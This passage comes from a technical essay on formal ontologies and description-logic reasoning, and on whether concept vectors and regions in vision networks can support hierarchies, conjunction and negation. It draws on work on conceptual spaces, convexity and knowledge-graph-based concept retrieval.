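| Disjointness, C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both C and D | I(C) ∩ I(D) = ∅ |
| Class membership, C(a) | The individual a is a C | I(a) ∈ I(C) |
| Relation, r(a, b) | a has relation r to b | (I(a), I(b)) ∈ I(r) |

The symbol ⊥ stands for the class with no members. A class D subsumes a class C when every C is necessarily a D.

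The first three kinds of axiom concern whole classes, and the last two record facts about individuals. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, reserves the word "ontology" for statements that a community takes to be always true because of what its words mean. He assigns facts that depend on the current situation, such as where Zara is standing, to the rest of a knowledge base. Other authors, including Lima and colleagues, use "ontology" for both parts together.

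### Two consequences and a contradiction

A small ontology of zebras needs three axioms:

1. Zebra ⊑ Equid ⊓ ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern (every zebra is an equid with some striped pattern)
2. Equid ⊑ Mammal (every equid is a mammal)
3. Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥ (nothing is both a mammal and a fish)

The five-member interpretation makes all three axioms true, so it is a model of the ontology. A statement follows from an ontology if it is true in every model. In the five-member model, every mammal is an equid, but that does not follow from the ontology, because another model could include a dog.

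The axioms entail Zebra ⊑ Mammal, because every zebra is an equid (axiom 1) and every equid is a mammal (axiom 2). Together with axiom 3, this entails Zebra ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥, which means that no zebra is a fish.

Programs called reasoners find such consequences. They cannot check every model, since there are infinitely many, so they commonly use the tableau method, which searches for a counterexample. To test whether Zebra ⊑ Mammal follows, the reasoner assumes that some x is a zebra and not a mammal. Axiom 1 implies that x is an equid and that some y is a striped pattern of x. Axiom 2 then implies that x is a mammal, which contradicts the assumption. There is no other way to build a counterexample, so Zebra ⊑ Mammal follows.

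The search is harder when axioms contain "or", because the reasoner may have to try each alternative. For the full logic behind OWL, reasoning time can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. Many large ontologies therefore use simpler logics. One of these, EL, has conjunction and "has some" but no general negation. With the symbol ⊥ added, it can express the three zebra axioms.

Suppose someone correctly records Fish(Dora) but, misled by the word "zebrafish", also records Zebra(Dora). Axioms 1 and 2 make Dora a mammal, but axiom 3 rules out mammals that are fish. The five statements are inconsistent because no interpretation makes them all true. Every statement follows from them, including "Hal is a fish", because they have no model in which it could be false. Lima and colleagues note that, in practice, an inconsistency indicates a modelling error.

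If the same person had instead added the axiom Zebrafish ⊑ Zebra ⊓ Fish without recording any zebrafish, the ontology would still be consistent, but it would imply that zebrafish don't exist. A reasoner can detect classes that cannot have members, and an ontologist can then look for the mistake.

The reasoner does all this without any information about what zebras look like. The three axioms are also true of whole numbers if Zebra stands for the multiples of 8, Equid and StripedPattern both stand for the multiples of 4, Mammal stands for the even numbers, Fish stands for the odd numbers, and hasPattern relates each even number to its half. Axiom 1 holds because every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, and its half is also a multiple of 4.

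Guarino calls the interpretations people have in mind the intended models. An ontology is a set of axioms whose models approximate these as closely as possible, but it usually has other models too. Adding axioms can exclude some of the unintended models, but replacing the members of a model's domain, one for one, with other objects always leaves the axioms true. This is a precise form of Harnad's point that definitions alone do not connect a word to what it describes.

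### Describing zebras and defining them

Axiom 1 gives conditions that every zebra must meet, but it does not define "zebra". A definition requires an equivalence axiom:

Zebra ≡ Equid ⊓ ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern

With this axiom, being a striped equid is also sufficient for being a zebra. Gruber's system Ontolingua, which translates ontologies between different programs' formats, has a separate keyword for each case. The keyword ":def" introduces necessary conditions, and ":iff-def" introduces conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The difference affects what a reasoner can conclude about an animal:

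| Known about the animal | With "every zebra is a striped equid" | With "zebra means striped equid" |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | It is an equid with a striped pattern | It is an equid with a striped pattern |
| It is an equid with a striped pattern | It may or may not be a zebra | It is a zebra |
| It is an equid without a striped pattern | It is not a zebra | It is not a zebra |

Under the stronger axiom, a reasoner would classify the Somali wild ass, an equid with striped legs, as a zebra. The weaker axiom avoids this error, but both axioms require every zebra to be striped, so a zebra born without stripes would contradict them.

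An ontologist may accept such exceptions for simplicity. One of Lima and colleagues' examples is the axiom that everyone who directs a film likes it. They admit that this is questionable, but point out that an ontology reflects its designer's view of a domain, with simplifications that make sense for a particular use. A reasoner, however, applies the axiom to every director.

### The open-world assumption

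Suppose a photograph's record lists Hal as an equid and does not mention stripes. Many database systems make the closed-world assumption, so they would treat the missing information as false and conclude that Hal is not a zebra. Description logics make the open-world assumption, under which a statement may be true even if it can't be derived. Some models of the record give Hal stripes and others do not, so neither "Hal is a zebra" nor "Hal is not a zebra" follows. To rule out that Hal is a zebra, someone would have to record that Hal has no striped pattern.

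The open-world assumption suits image annotations because people rarely list everything a picture shows and hardly ever list what it lacks. It also allows for things that nobody has named. For example, if the record contains only Zebra(Zara), axiom 1 implies that Zara has a striped pattern, even though the record does not name one.

The assumption can also hide mistakes. Lazzari and colleagues describe a music ontology in which only artists can influence artists. If a program misreads a sentence and records that the label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths, a reasoner concludes that Dischord Records is an artist. This causes a contradiction because another axiom makes artists and labels disjoint. Without that axiom, the reasoner would treat Dischord Records as both. Similarly, if an ontology allows each zebra only one coat pattern and a record lists two for Zara, an OWL reasoner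 concludes that the two names refer to the same pattern, unless they are declared different.

Real ontologies often lack axioms, which is a problem in practice. *NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an ontology which states that every Persian cat is a pet cat, every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but not that every pet cat is a cat. A reasoner therefore cannot derive that pet cats are animals, although the names make this obvious to a human reader.

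Their system uses a language model to suggest the missing link. It first looks for classes that could connect the two terms, such as Cat, and then checks whether each connection is plausible. They tested it on questions built by removing axioms from ontologies of food, genes and medicine. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.970 for judging whether a subclass statement was plausible, and the best score for identifying the missing axioms was 0.894. The suggestions are guesses based on the meaning of the names, whereas a reasoner's conclusions are certain if the axioms are true.

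### Links and definitions in knowledge graphs

"Knowledge graph" is a loose term for a network of entities and labelled links. Each link consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (zebra, subclass of, equid). In an earlier paper, *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues distinguish OWL ontologies, which model conceptual knowledge, from knowledge graphs, which mostly record facts. The boundary is not sharp, since a knowledge graph can include an ontology and a program can store OWL axioms as links.

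The label on a link has no meaning for a program until someone specifies one. Lima and colleagues explain that in RDF, the web's standard format for such links, labels only distinguish parts of the graph. A program that supports only RDF cannot combine (zebra, subclass of, equid) with (equid, subclass of, mammal) to conclude that zebras are mammals. It needs an additional standard, such as OWL, that defines "subclass of".

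Four well-known resources differ greatly in how much formal meaning they contain. Here, the example of an OWL ontology is SNOMED CT, a medical terminology.

| Resource | Contents | Definitions | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Sets of synonyms, linked by relations such as "kind of" and "part of" | In prose only | About 118,000 synonym sets in version 3.0 (2006) |
| ConceptNet | Everyday words and phrases, linked by relations such as "used for" | None; only links | More than 8 million nodes and 21 million links in version 5.5 (2017) |
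| Wikidata | Items for people, places, publications and much else, with a hierarchy of classes | Mostly links, with some disjointness statements | Over 113 million items (August 2024) |
| SNOMED CT | Medical terms such as diseases and procedures | Formal axioms, including equivalences for some terms | More than 350,000 concepts (2020) |

A program that follows WordNet's links can find out that a zebra is a kind of equine, but not that it is striped, because the black-and-white stripes are mentioned only in the prose definition. In ConceptNet, a link of the form (zebra, has property, striped) would connect the two words without specifying whether every zebra is striped or only most are. Neither resource would let a reasoner derive a contradiction from the statement that an animal is both a zebra and a fish.

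A resource's size is a poor guide to how much it can contribute to definitions. Wikidata had 117,468,720 items in May 2025, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, which Wikidata now keeps in a separate graph, according to Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2026).

Wikidata has an extensive class hierarchy, but nothing enforces its disjointness statements. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) found 758 statements that divide a class into non-overlapping subclasses, making 7,027 pairs of classes disjoint. Only 51 of these pairs had a class that belonged to both. But errors in a class near the top of the hierarchy carry down to everything below it, so there were about 10 million violations, nearly all involving individual items. An OWL reasoner that took every statement literally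 would find Wikidata inconsistent and could then derive any statement from it.

To find the sources of these errors, Doğan and Patel-Schneider looked for the most general class involved in each violation. This reduced the 10 million violations to 14,480 cases, of which 10,656 had the same cause. Wikidata used "gene" both for a sequence of bases, which is abstract information, and for the physical molecules in an organism. "Gene" was a subclass of "abstract entity", while many kinds of gene were also subclasses of "concrete object". Removing the link that made "gene" a subclass of "abstract entity" would resolve all 10,656 cases.

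Sometimes the disjointness statement is wrong. Wikidata divided vehicles into land vehicles, watercraft, aircraft and spacecraft, although a seaplane is both an aircraft and a watercraft. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which.

### Ontological commitment

An ontology's classes and relations determine which conclusions a reasoner can draw. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues illustrate this with dogs and cats. If an ontology groups them under "pet", it is easier to predict that they will appear near people than if it uses a zoological hierarchy. Suppose that a zoologist and a household write the following axioms:

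- **Zoologist:** Dog ⊑ Canid, Canid ⊑ Mammal, Goldfish ⊑ Fish, Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥
- **Household:** Dog ⊑ Pet, Goldfish ⊑ Pet, Pet ⊑ ∃livesWith.Person

The zoologist's axioms imply that every dog is a mammal and that no dog is a goldfish. The household's axioms imply neither of these, but they do imply that every dog and every goldfish lives with a person. That is false of stray dogs, though it may be good enough for a program that sorts family photographs.

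Gruber defines an ontological commitment as an agreement to use a shared vocabulary consistently. Guarino's more formal account starts from a problem with an earlier definition of a conceptualization as a set of objects and the relations that currently hold between them. Under that definition, the relation "above" for blocks on a table is the list of pairs in which one block is above another. Moving a block would change the list and therefore the conceptualization, although the meaning of "above" would stay the same.

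Guarino therefore treats the meaning of a relation as a function from possible situations to sets. If D is the set of objects and W is the set of possible situations, a relation between n objects is a function

ρ: W → 2^(Dⁿ)

where Dⁿ contains all sequences of n objects and 2^(Dⁿ) contains all sets of such sequences. For "above", n is 2 and ρ(w) is the set of pairs in which one block is above the other in situation w. For "striped", n is 1 and ρ(w) is the set of things that are striped in w. An ontological commitment assigns such a function to each class and relation name in a vocabulary. Guarino acknowledges that this account has drawbacks. For example, it cannot distinguish "triangle" from "trilateral", because every possible figure with three angles also has three sides.

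Two people can accept the same axioms but have different commitments. A zoologist may use "cat" for the whole cat family, including lions, while a household uses it only for house cats. Both would accept Cat ⊑ Mammal. But if someone merges the two ontologies and keeps the household's axiom Cat ⊑ Pet, the result implies that lions are pets. Guarino warns that combining separately written ontologies can fail like this, because their axioms may be compatible even when their intended meanings are not. He recommends that the people writing them agree on a common ontology of very general terms, such as "object" and "event", and define the more specific terms using those.

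Under Gruber's criterion, a program commits to an ontology if its observable behaviour is logically consistent with the axioms. The program can store its knowledge in any form and need not be able to answer every question. An image classifier could therefore commit to the zebra ontology by never labelling the same animal as both a zebra and a fish. Methods that compile axioms into a classifier's training are meant to produce this kind of consistency. For Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, verifying a vision model's ontological commitment also includes checking whether it has learned the right concepts and the relations between them, which requires examining its activations as well as its outputs.

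## Where similarity and definition give different answers

To check whether a vision model has learned the right concepts, one first has to decide what would count as a concept inside the model. Analysts usually look for a concept activation vector, whereas the concepts of an ontology are symbols with logical relations to one another. The argument that a vector cannot be a concept in this sense has three premises:

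1. Analysts compare vectors by similarity, which is symmetric and not transitive. Subsumption is transitive, and between two different classes it holds in one direction only.
2. A vector with a threshold defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces cannot form the hierarchies that ontologies contain.
3. Adding two vectors does not give the conjunction of two concepts, and reversing a vector does not give a concept's negation.

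If the premises are true, a vector lacks the relations that make something a concept in an ontology, however well it classifies images. The argument works against a single vector, but it is much weaker against regions with other shapes, and part of it fails for the activations that networks actually produce.

### Similarity and subsumption

Suppose a network's vectors for three animals are (1, 0) for "tiger", (0.8, 0.6) for "zebra" and (0.28, 0.96) for "horse". All three have length 1, so their dot products are their cosine similarities:

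tiger · zebra = 0.8

zebra · horse = 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.8

tiger · horse = 0.28

The zebra may resemble the tiger in its stripes and the horse in its build, which leaves the tiger and the horse with little in common. In general, if two vectors have cosines a and b with a third, the cosine between them can be as low as

ab − √(1 − a²) · √(1 − b²)

If vectors A and B have a cosine of 0.8, and so do B and C, the cosine between A and C can be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. One more step of 0.8 can bring it down to −0.35. Subsumption, by contrast, holds along a chain of any length. If all zebras are equids and all equids are mammals, then all zebras are mammals.

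Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so the cosine between "zebra" and "equid" cannot show which class is more general, or whether either includes the other. Brown hair and black hair have similar vectors, but neither is a kind of the other. Lee and colleagues list "is similar to" as a relation that an ontology could contain alongside "is a subclass of". On this view, measuring similarity is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for subsumption.

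Reasoning often requires two uses of a word to express the same concept, not just similar ones. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, take an example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "rabbits" means the same thing both times.

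The premise about similarity is therefore true, but it concerns only comparisons between vectors. A linear classifier also has a threshold, so it defines a set of activations, and one classifier's set can include another's.

### Half-spaces and hierarchies

Suppose a concept's classifier accepts an activation z when w·z + b > 0, where w has length 1. The accepted activations form a half-space whose normal, w, is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the accepted side. For every dog to be an animal, the "dog" half-space must lie inside the "animal" half-space, which is possible only if their normals are identical.

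To prove this, let w₁ and b₁ belong to "dog" and w₂ and b₂ to "animal", and suppose the normals differ, so that c = w₁·w₂ is less than 1. Take any point z in the "dog" half-space and move it to z + t(w₁ − w₂). The two classifiers then give it these scores:

dog: w₁·z + b₁ + t(1 − c)

animal: w₂·z + b₂ − t(1 − c)

As t grows, the "dog" score rises and the "animal" score falls without limit, so the point eventually counts as a dog but not as an animal. This happens even if the cosine between the normals is 0.999.

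"Cat" must also lie inside "animal", so its half-space has the same normal as those of "animal" and "dog". One of the half-spaces for "dog" and "cat" therefore contains the other, so either every dog is a cat or every cat is a dog. Two half-spaces can be disjoint only if their normals point in opposite directions, and then they cannot both lie inside "animal".

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding*, found similar restrictions in methods that represent the entities of a knowledge graph as vectors. These methods score how plausible each relation is between two entities. The pairs that score above a threshold form a region, and one relation implies another if its region lies inside the other's. The widely used method DistMult can represent only a very restricted class of subsumption hierarchies, so it cannot learn other hierarchies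 from data.

However, the proof about half-spaces uses points that may be far from any activation a network produces. Suppose all dog pictures have activations near (2, 1), cat pictures near (2, −1) and car pictures near (−2, 0). The rule "animal if z₁ > 0" accepts the dogs and cats, "dog if z₂ > 0.5" accepts only the dogs, and "cat if z₂ < −0.5" accepts only the cats. The "dog" half-space also contains (−5, 3), which is not in "animal", but this does not matter if no image has that activation. The hierarchy is correct on the activations that occur, even though the cosine between the normals of "dog" and "animal" is 0.

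There is some evidence that real models have a suitable geometry. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between the vectors of a general concept and a more specific one, such as "mammal" and "dog". The difference between the two vectors was roughly perpendicular to the general one. If p is the vector for "mammal" and p + d is the vector for "dog", with d perpendicular to p, then

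(p + d) · p = p · p

"Dog" and "cat" therefore both lie exactly as far along the "mammal" direction as "mammal" itself, so a single threshold on that direction can accept both. The differences that distinguish sibling concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", had an average cosine of about −0.30 with each other, which helps to separate the siblings.

An inclusion that holds on observed activations is weaker than an axiom. If every dog in a collection of family photographs is a pet, the activations of dog pictures may lie inside the region for "pet" as fully as they lie inside the region for "animal". An analyst could not tell from these activations that a dog must be an animal but need not be a pet. The inclusion may also fail when an analyst moves activations far along a vector, since this can produce points that no image would.

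Other shapes avoid the restriction even over the whole space. A large disc can contain two smaller discs that do not overlap, and a concept activation region, which has a curved boundary, can also contain separate smaller regions. The premise about half-spaces is correct, but it only rules out hierarchies in which concepts have flat boundaries that must hold over the whole space.

### Sums and opposites

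Some work on concept vectors treats addition as a kind of "and". Lee and colleagues cite the finding that the vectors for "wood" and "green" add up to something close to the vector for "tree". But the score for a sum is only the sum of the scores:

(v₁ + v₂) · z = v₁·z + v₂·z

Suppose a picture of a shaggy rug scores 5 for "fluffy" and 0 for "ear", while a picture of a kitten's ear scores 2 for each. Adding the scores gives the rug 5 and the kitten 4, so any threshold on the sum that accepts the kitten also accepts the rug. A conjunction requires each score to be high enough on its own. The activations that meet both requirements form the overlap of two half-spaces, usually a wedge, which no single vector and threshold can describe.

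Even the wedge does not capture "fluffy ear". A picture of a hairless cat on a shaggy rug shows something fluffy and it shows an ear, but it does not show a fluffy ear. With a relation "shows" between an image and its contents, a description logic can express the difference:

∃shows.Fluffy ⊓ ∃shows.Ear (the image shows something fluffy and shows an ear)

∃shows.(Fluffy ⊓ Ear) (the image shows an ear that is fluffy)

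Any image that contains a striped triangle also contains stripes and a triangle, but an image can contain both without containing a striped triangle. An analyst can rule out some of these images by testing for both concepts at the same position in a layer's grid. A network can also learn such combinations, as the classifiers for striped triangles did, but adding the vectors for "striped" and "triangle" does not recover what it has learned.

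If an analyst reverses the signs of both w and b, the new half-space contains exactly the activations that the old one left out, apart from those on the boundary, which matches negation well. The match is worse if one interprets the reversed vector as a direction, because the images furthest along it tend to show the opposite of the concept, and most things that lack a property do not have the opposite property.

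Two concepts whose vectors have a strongly negative cosine can be closely related in meaning, as the two ends of one scale. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) found clear examples in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on its activations and looked for pairs of features whose vectors pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. The pairs included white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. The direction opposite to "white shirt" represents black shirts, rather than everything that isn't a white shirt, such as green shirts and trees.

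DINOv2 also had features that worked more like a logical "not". For several classes, including "rabbit", one of the three most important features was active on the patches around the object but not on the object itself. When Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit, the feature was no longer active in the rest of the picture. They call these features "Elsewhere" concepts and describe them as a conditional negation, roughly "this patch is not the rabbit, but there is a rabbit in the image". A heat map of such a feature would highlight grass or sky, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background.

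Cones allow negation without this problem. A convex cone is a set of vectors closed under addition and under multiplication by positive numbers. The negation of a cone is its polar, the set of all vectors whose dot product with every member of the cone is zero or less. If "striped" is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, then "not striped" is the opposite quarter, where neither is positive. The point (−1, 2) lies in neither quarter, so it represents something not known to be either striped or unstriped, which fits the open-world assumption. The "or" of two cones is the smallest convex cone that contains both, so (−1, 2) still counts as "striped or not striped".

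Axis-aligned cones, which restrict each coordinate separately, suit the description logic ALC, which includes "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) explains that the operations needed to model these terms keep the cones axis-aligned. The survey *Ontology Embedding* (2024) notes that the cones can leave open whether an individual belongs to a class when the ontology does not settle the question. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2024) states that methods based on these cones are sound and complete for two fragments of ALC. These results show that a geometric representation can support logical reasoning. However, researchers designed the cones for ontologies, and there is no particular reason to expect an image classifier's activations to be arranged in this way.

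### Images and the things they show

A concept activation vector sorts images, while an ontology like the one about zebras sorts the things in them, so not all of the ontology's axioms can be used to check a classifier's labels for whole images. Subclass axioms carry over to images because every picture that shows a zebra shows an equid, but disjointness axioms do not. No zebra is a horse, but a photograph can show one of each, so a network can correctly report both "zebra" and "horse" for that photograph. The labels would contradict each other only if the network applied both to the same animal.

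A photograph of a horse in a striped blanket makes the difference visible. A "striped" vector should respond to the picture, because it does contain stripes, and the response may raise the score for "zebra". An ontologist can separate the cases by using different relations:

Zebra ⊑ Equid ⊓ ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern

BlanketedHorse ⊑ Horse ⊓ ∃wears.(Blanket ⊓ ∃hasPattern.StripedPattern)

In the second axiom, the stripes belong to the blanket, so nothing follows about the horse's coat. This distinction is precise, but a reasoner can use it only if a person or a program has already done the hardest part, which is working out from the pixels which object the stripes belong to.

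Similarity handles a zebra without stripes better than definition does. The animal still has a zebra's build and upright mane, so a "zebra" vector that reflects these features could give it a fairly high score. In the ontology, a record of such an animal contradicts the first axiom. Dropping stripes from the axiom would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove a useful description of almost all zebras. Biologists can use descent instead, since an animal with zebra parents is a zebra whatever its coat looks like, but a photograph rarely provides that information.

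Some concepts have no characteristic appearance. Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties that CEOs wear. But a CEO is someone who holds a particular position in a company, and an actor in the same suit does not. The vector captured how CEOs looked in the example pictures, so a high TCAV score for it would not show that a network has learned what a CEO is.

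"Pet" is a similar case. A stray dog may look exactly like a pet dog, whereas a pet dog and a pet goldfish look almost nothing alike. A vector learned from pictures of pets might respond to collars, sofas and fish tanks, and it could be quite accurate on ordinary photographs. An ontologist would define "pet" by the animal's relation to a person. This definition correctly excludes the stray, but applying it requires facts that are usually not in the picture.

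### The case for similarity

The hard cases so far involve concepts presumed to have a correct definition, even if nobody can apply it to a photograph. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that many ordinary words have no correct definition. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considered board games, card games, ball games and children's games, and found no feature that all of them share. Some involve competition, some luck and some skill, and each resembles some of the others in some respects. He compared these similarities to the resemblances among members of a family. People use "game" without difficulty, so they do not seem to need a definition.

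An ontologist can define "game" as anything that belongs to one of a list of kinds of game. But the list gives no criterion for deciding whether a newly invented pastime is a game, so someone has to extend it each time. A system based on similarity can classify new cases by how closely they resemble known ones.

This supports defining concepts by examples, but not necessarily representing them as vectors. Representing "game" as a direction requires assuming that all games differ from other things in roughly the same way, which Wittgenstein denied. Pictures of chess and football probably produce separate groups of activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept density compares a new activation with each example, so it suits a family resemblance better than a single vector does.

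In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for "bird", and recognise typical members faster. A linear classifier's score comes in degrees, so it matches typicality more naturally than membership in a class defined by axioms, which is all or nothing. Rosch also studied the level at which people prefer to categorise. *A model of the emergence and evolution of integrated worldviews* (2010) summarises her view that basic categories such as "cat" reflect properties that tend to occur together, with "tabby" below them and "animal" above. If that is right, example images should work better for "cat" than for "animal", whose members share fewer visible properties.

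However, a concept can have more and less typical members and still have a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both fit the definition equally well. People may use typical examples to recognise members quickly and a definition to decide what belongs. If so, resembling typical zebras would be good evidence that an animal is a zebra, but would not make it one.

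### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a position between definitions and pure similarity. His theory of conceptual spaces represents a concept as a region of a space whose dimensions stand for qualities. *Y & X* (2026) gives the example of "blue", a region defined by ranges of hue, saturation and lightness. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) describes the theory as a bridge between symbolic models and neural networks. Distances in the space measure similarity, and regions can include and exclude one another as classes do.

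Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts form convex regions. A region S is convex if, for all points x and y in S and every t between 0 and 1,

tx + (1 − t)y is also in S

Any colour between two shades of blue is also blue. This helps explain how people can learn a concept from a few examples, since the cases between those examples also belong to the concept. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) explains that one can treat the centre of a concept's region as its prototype and closeness to the centre as typicality. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) adds that one can also form the regions from individual examples, and that their shape can reflect background knowledge.

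Convex regions arise naturally if people assign each thing to the nearest prototype. A point z is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when

‖z − p‖² < ‖z − q‖², which simplifies to 2(p − q)·z > ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

The second inequality defines a half-space. The region around p is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each rival prototype, so it is convex. If the only prototypes are the average of the concept images and the average of the other images, the normal to the boundary is the difference between the two averages. A concept vector computed this way is therefore a very simple prototype theory, in which everything other than the concept has a single prototype.

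The three shapes differ in which logical operations they support:

| | Half-space | Convex region | Axis-aligned cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two disjoint classes lie inside a third? | No | Yes | Yes, if one ignores the shared origin |
| "And" | Usually a wedge | Always convex | Always an axis-aligned cone |
| "Or" | Usually not a half-space | Often not convex | The smallest convex cone containing both |
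| "Not" | The opposite half-space | Usually not convex | The polar cone |

*Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) names negation as an open problem for the theory because the negation of a convex concept may not be convex. The colours that are not blue, for example, surround the blue region, so they do not form a convex region. Gärdenfors can accept this, since "not blue" is hardly a natural concept, but ontologies often use classes defined by negation.

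Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove, however, that convex regions can exactly represent any ontology written in a certain family of rules, which covers several important description logics. The facts one reads off the regions are then consistent and include all their consequences. To represent relations, they place pairs of things in a larger space. In one of their examples, each person is a point on a line, "husband" and "wife" are separate intervals, and "married" is a polygon in the plane of all pairs. In principle, "lives with" could also have such a region, which would allow "pet" to be represented too.

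It is less certain that image networks have convex concepts. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested this for the classes that networks predict in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). They took pairs of activations that a network assigns to the same class, placed ten points on the straight line between them, and ran these points through the remaining layers. The convexity score is the share of points that stay in the class. A second score uses chains of neighbouring activations instead of straight lines. In networks for images, sound, text, body movement and blood cells, both scores were well above those for random labels, and they generally rose with further training on the classes.

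Part of this result is guaranteed by the last layer, where the network chooses the class with the highest weighted sum. Each class region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. The regions also never overlap. If a network's labels included both "dog" and "animal", it would give each picture at most one of them, so neither class could include the other.

Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before the additional training were easier to recognise afterwards. *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025), an announcement by the researchers' university, presents this as a rule that more convexity means better learning. But the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% or 6% of the variation. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski,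 Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that the convexity of vision transformers also correlates with their agreement with human behaviour. None of these findings shows that an attribute such as "striped", which is not one of a network's classes, has a convex region.

Fel and colleagues apply Gärdenfors's idea to parts of an activation. They suggest that the activation of an image patch is a sum of several mixtures, one of which might place the patch among animals, another among colours and a third among textures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmark points, such as "rabbit" or "brown", so it stays inside a convex region. Transformers are well suited to this because each attention head computes a weighted average and the network adds the results. About ten landmarks per image were enough to reproduce DINOv2's activations as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did. Fel and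 colleagues call the evidence preliminary, since other geometries could produce the same patterns.

They also found that the straight line between two activations quickly leaves the area where real activations lie. This need not conflict with the findings of Tětková and colleagues, because a network can assign a point to the right class even if no image would produce that point. But the result suggests that, to strengthen a concept, an analyst should move the activation towards a landmark and stop there, instead of continuing along a vector.

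If activations are sums of this kind, one layer's activations do not determine which regions were added. For example, the interval from 0 to 3 is the sum of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, but also of two intervals from 0 to 1.5. Fel and colleagues conclude that identifying the regions would require information from earlier layers.

Conceptual spaces also need meaningful dimensions, such as hue and lightness, but the units of a network usually have no obvious interpretation. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) notes that suitable dimensions are especially hard to find for abstract concepts, because the relevant qualities are not perceptual. The theory is therefore more useful for "blue" and "striped" than for "CEO".

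### What a grounded concept requires

Suppose someone connects the symbol "striped" in an ontology to a vector or region in a network. The network has the concept that the symbol stands for only if the link has a fixed reference, the link supports correct inferences, and the network uses it.

A symbol has a fixed reference if it applies to the same things whichever pictures the analyst collected. The vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues learned from two image collections lack this, because vectors with the same label were almost unrelated. A good test of whether a network computes a property changes only that property. Lovering and Pavlick generated images of simple shapes that were identical except for one attribute, such as a clean or a fuzzy outline, and checked whether a network's label changed as it should. Such a test requires a clear criterion for the attribute. *Teaching deep networks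 to see shape* points out that being cat-shaped has no formal definition, so nobody can test whether a network computes it. Definitions are therefore useful even to someone who works only with examples.

Inferences are correct when the links for different symbols respect the axioms. Whatever the network represents as a zebra it should also represent as an equid, and never as a fish. Axioms alone cannot determine what a symbol refers to, since the zebra axioms are also true of multiples of 8. Linking each symbol to the right things doesn't guarantee correct inferences either, because accurate classifiers for "zebra" and "equid" can still give inconsistent answers about an unusual animal.

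Third, the model must use the representation. Even a reliable "striped" classifier whose results fit every axiom does not explain the label "zebra" if the network does not use stripes to assign that label.

Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions for concepts into tests. They created 18 classes with invented names such as "dax", each combining a layout, a shape and a kind of outline, and tested five networks. To pass, a network's label had to follow the visible attributes. A single procedure had to detect an attribute in every class that has it, including classes that were new to the procedure. Removing one attribute from the activations had to leave the others intact, and removing an attribute that defines a class had to reduce the network's accuracy on that class to chance.

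The networks did well on every test except the last. These results don't show whether the networks used the attributes, because the removal method deleted only the most prominent direction for each attribute. Lovering and Pavlick expect newer methods to give different results.

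## Example images drawn from a knowledge graph, and whether vectors follow its hierarchy

An analyst can give a symbol a more stable reference by using a knowledge graph to select the example images. The analyst then trains a linear classifier on them as usual. This links the two kinds of concept only loosely, because the graph isn't used to compute the vector and adds no axioms to the network. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) developed such a procedure in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* and tested whether the resulting vectors reflect the graph's hierarchy.

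### From a word to a set of pictures

An analyst who wants to test "house" first has to pick a sense of the word. The program lists four Wikidata items: a building to live in, a television drama, a genre of dance music and the lower house of the US Congress. Each item has its own identifier, so choosing the building excludes the other three. Likewise, the fruit apple is Q89 and the company Apple is Q312.

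The program then shows some examples. If they don't match what the analyst had in mind, the analyst can move up the hierarchy to "building" or down to "cottage" or "tree house", and can add such sub-concepts to the search. Tětková and colleagues took the hierarchy mostly from WordNet, so the analyst also has to choose a Wikidata item for each sub-concept.

Finally, the program searches Wikimedia Commons, a media archive linked to Wikidata, for pictures that depict the chosen item, one of its instances or any of its subclasses. For cats, the search found 31,158 pictures, compared with 1,080 in the hand-labelled Pascal VOC collection. The analyst usually draws 200 of the retrieved pictures at random as positive examples and adds 200 unrelated pictures as negatives.

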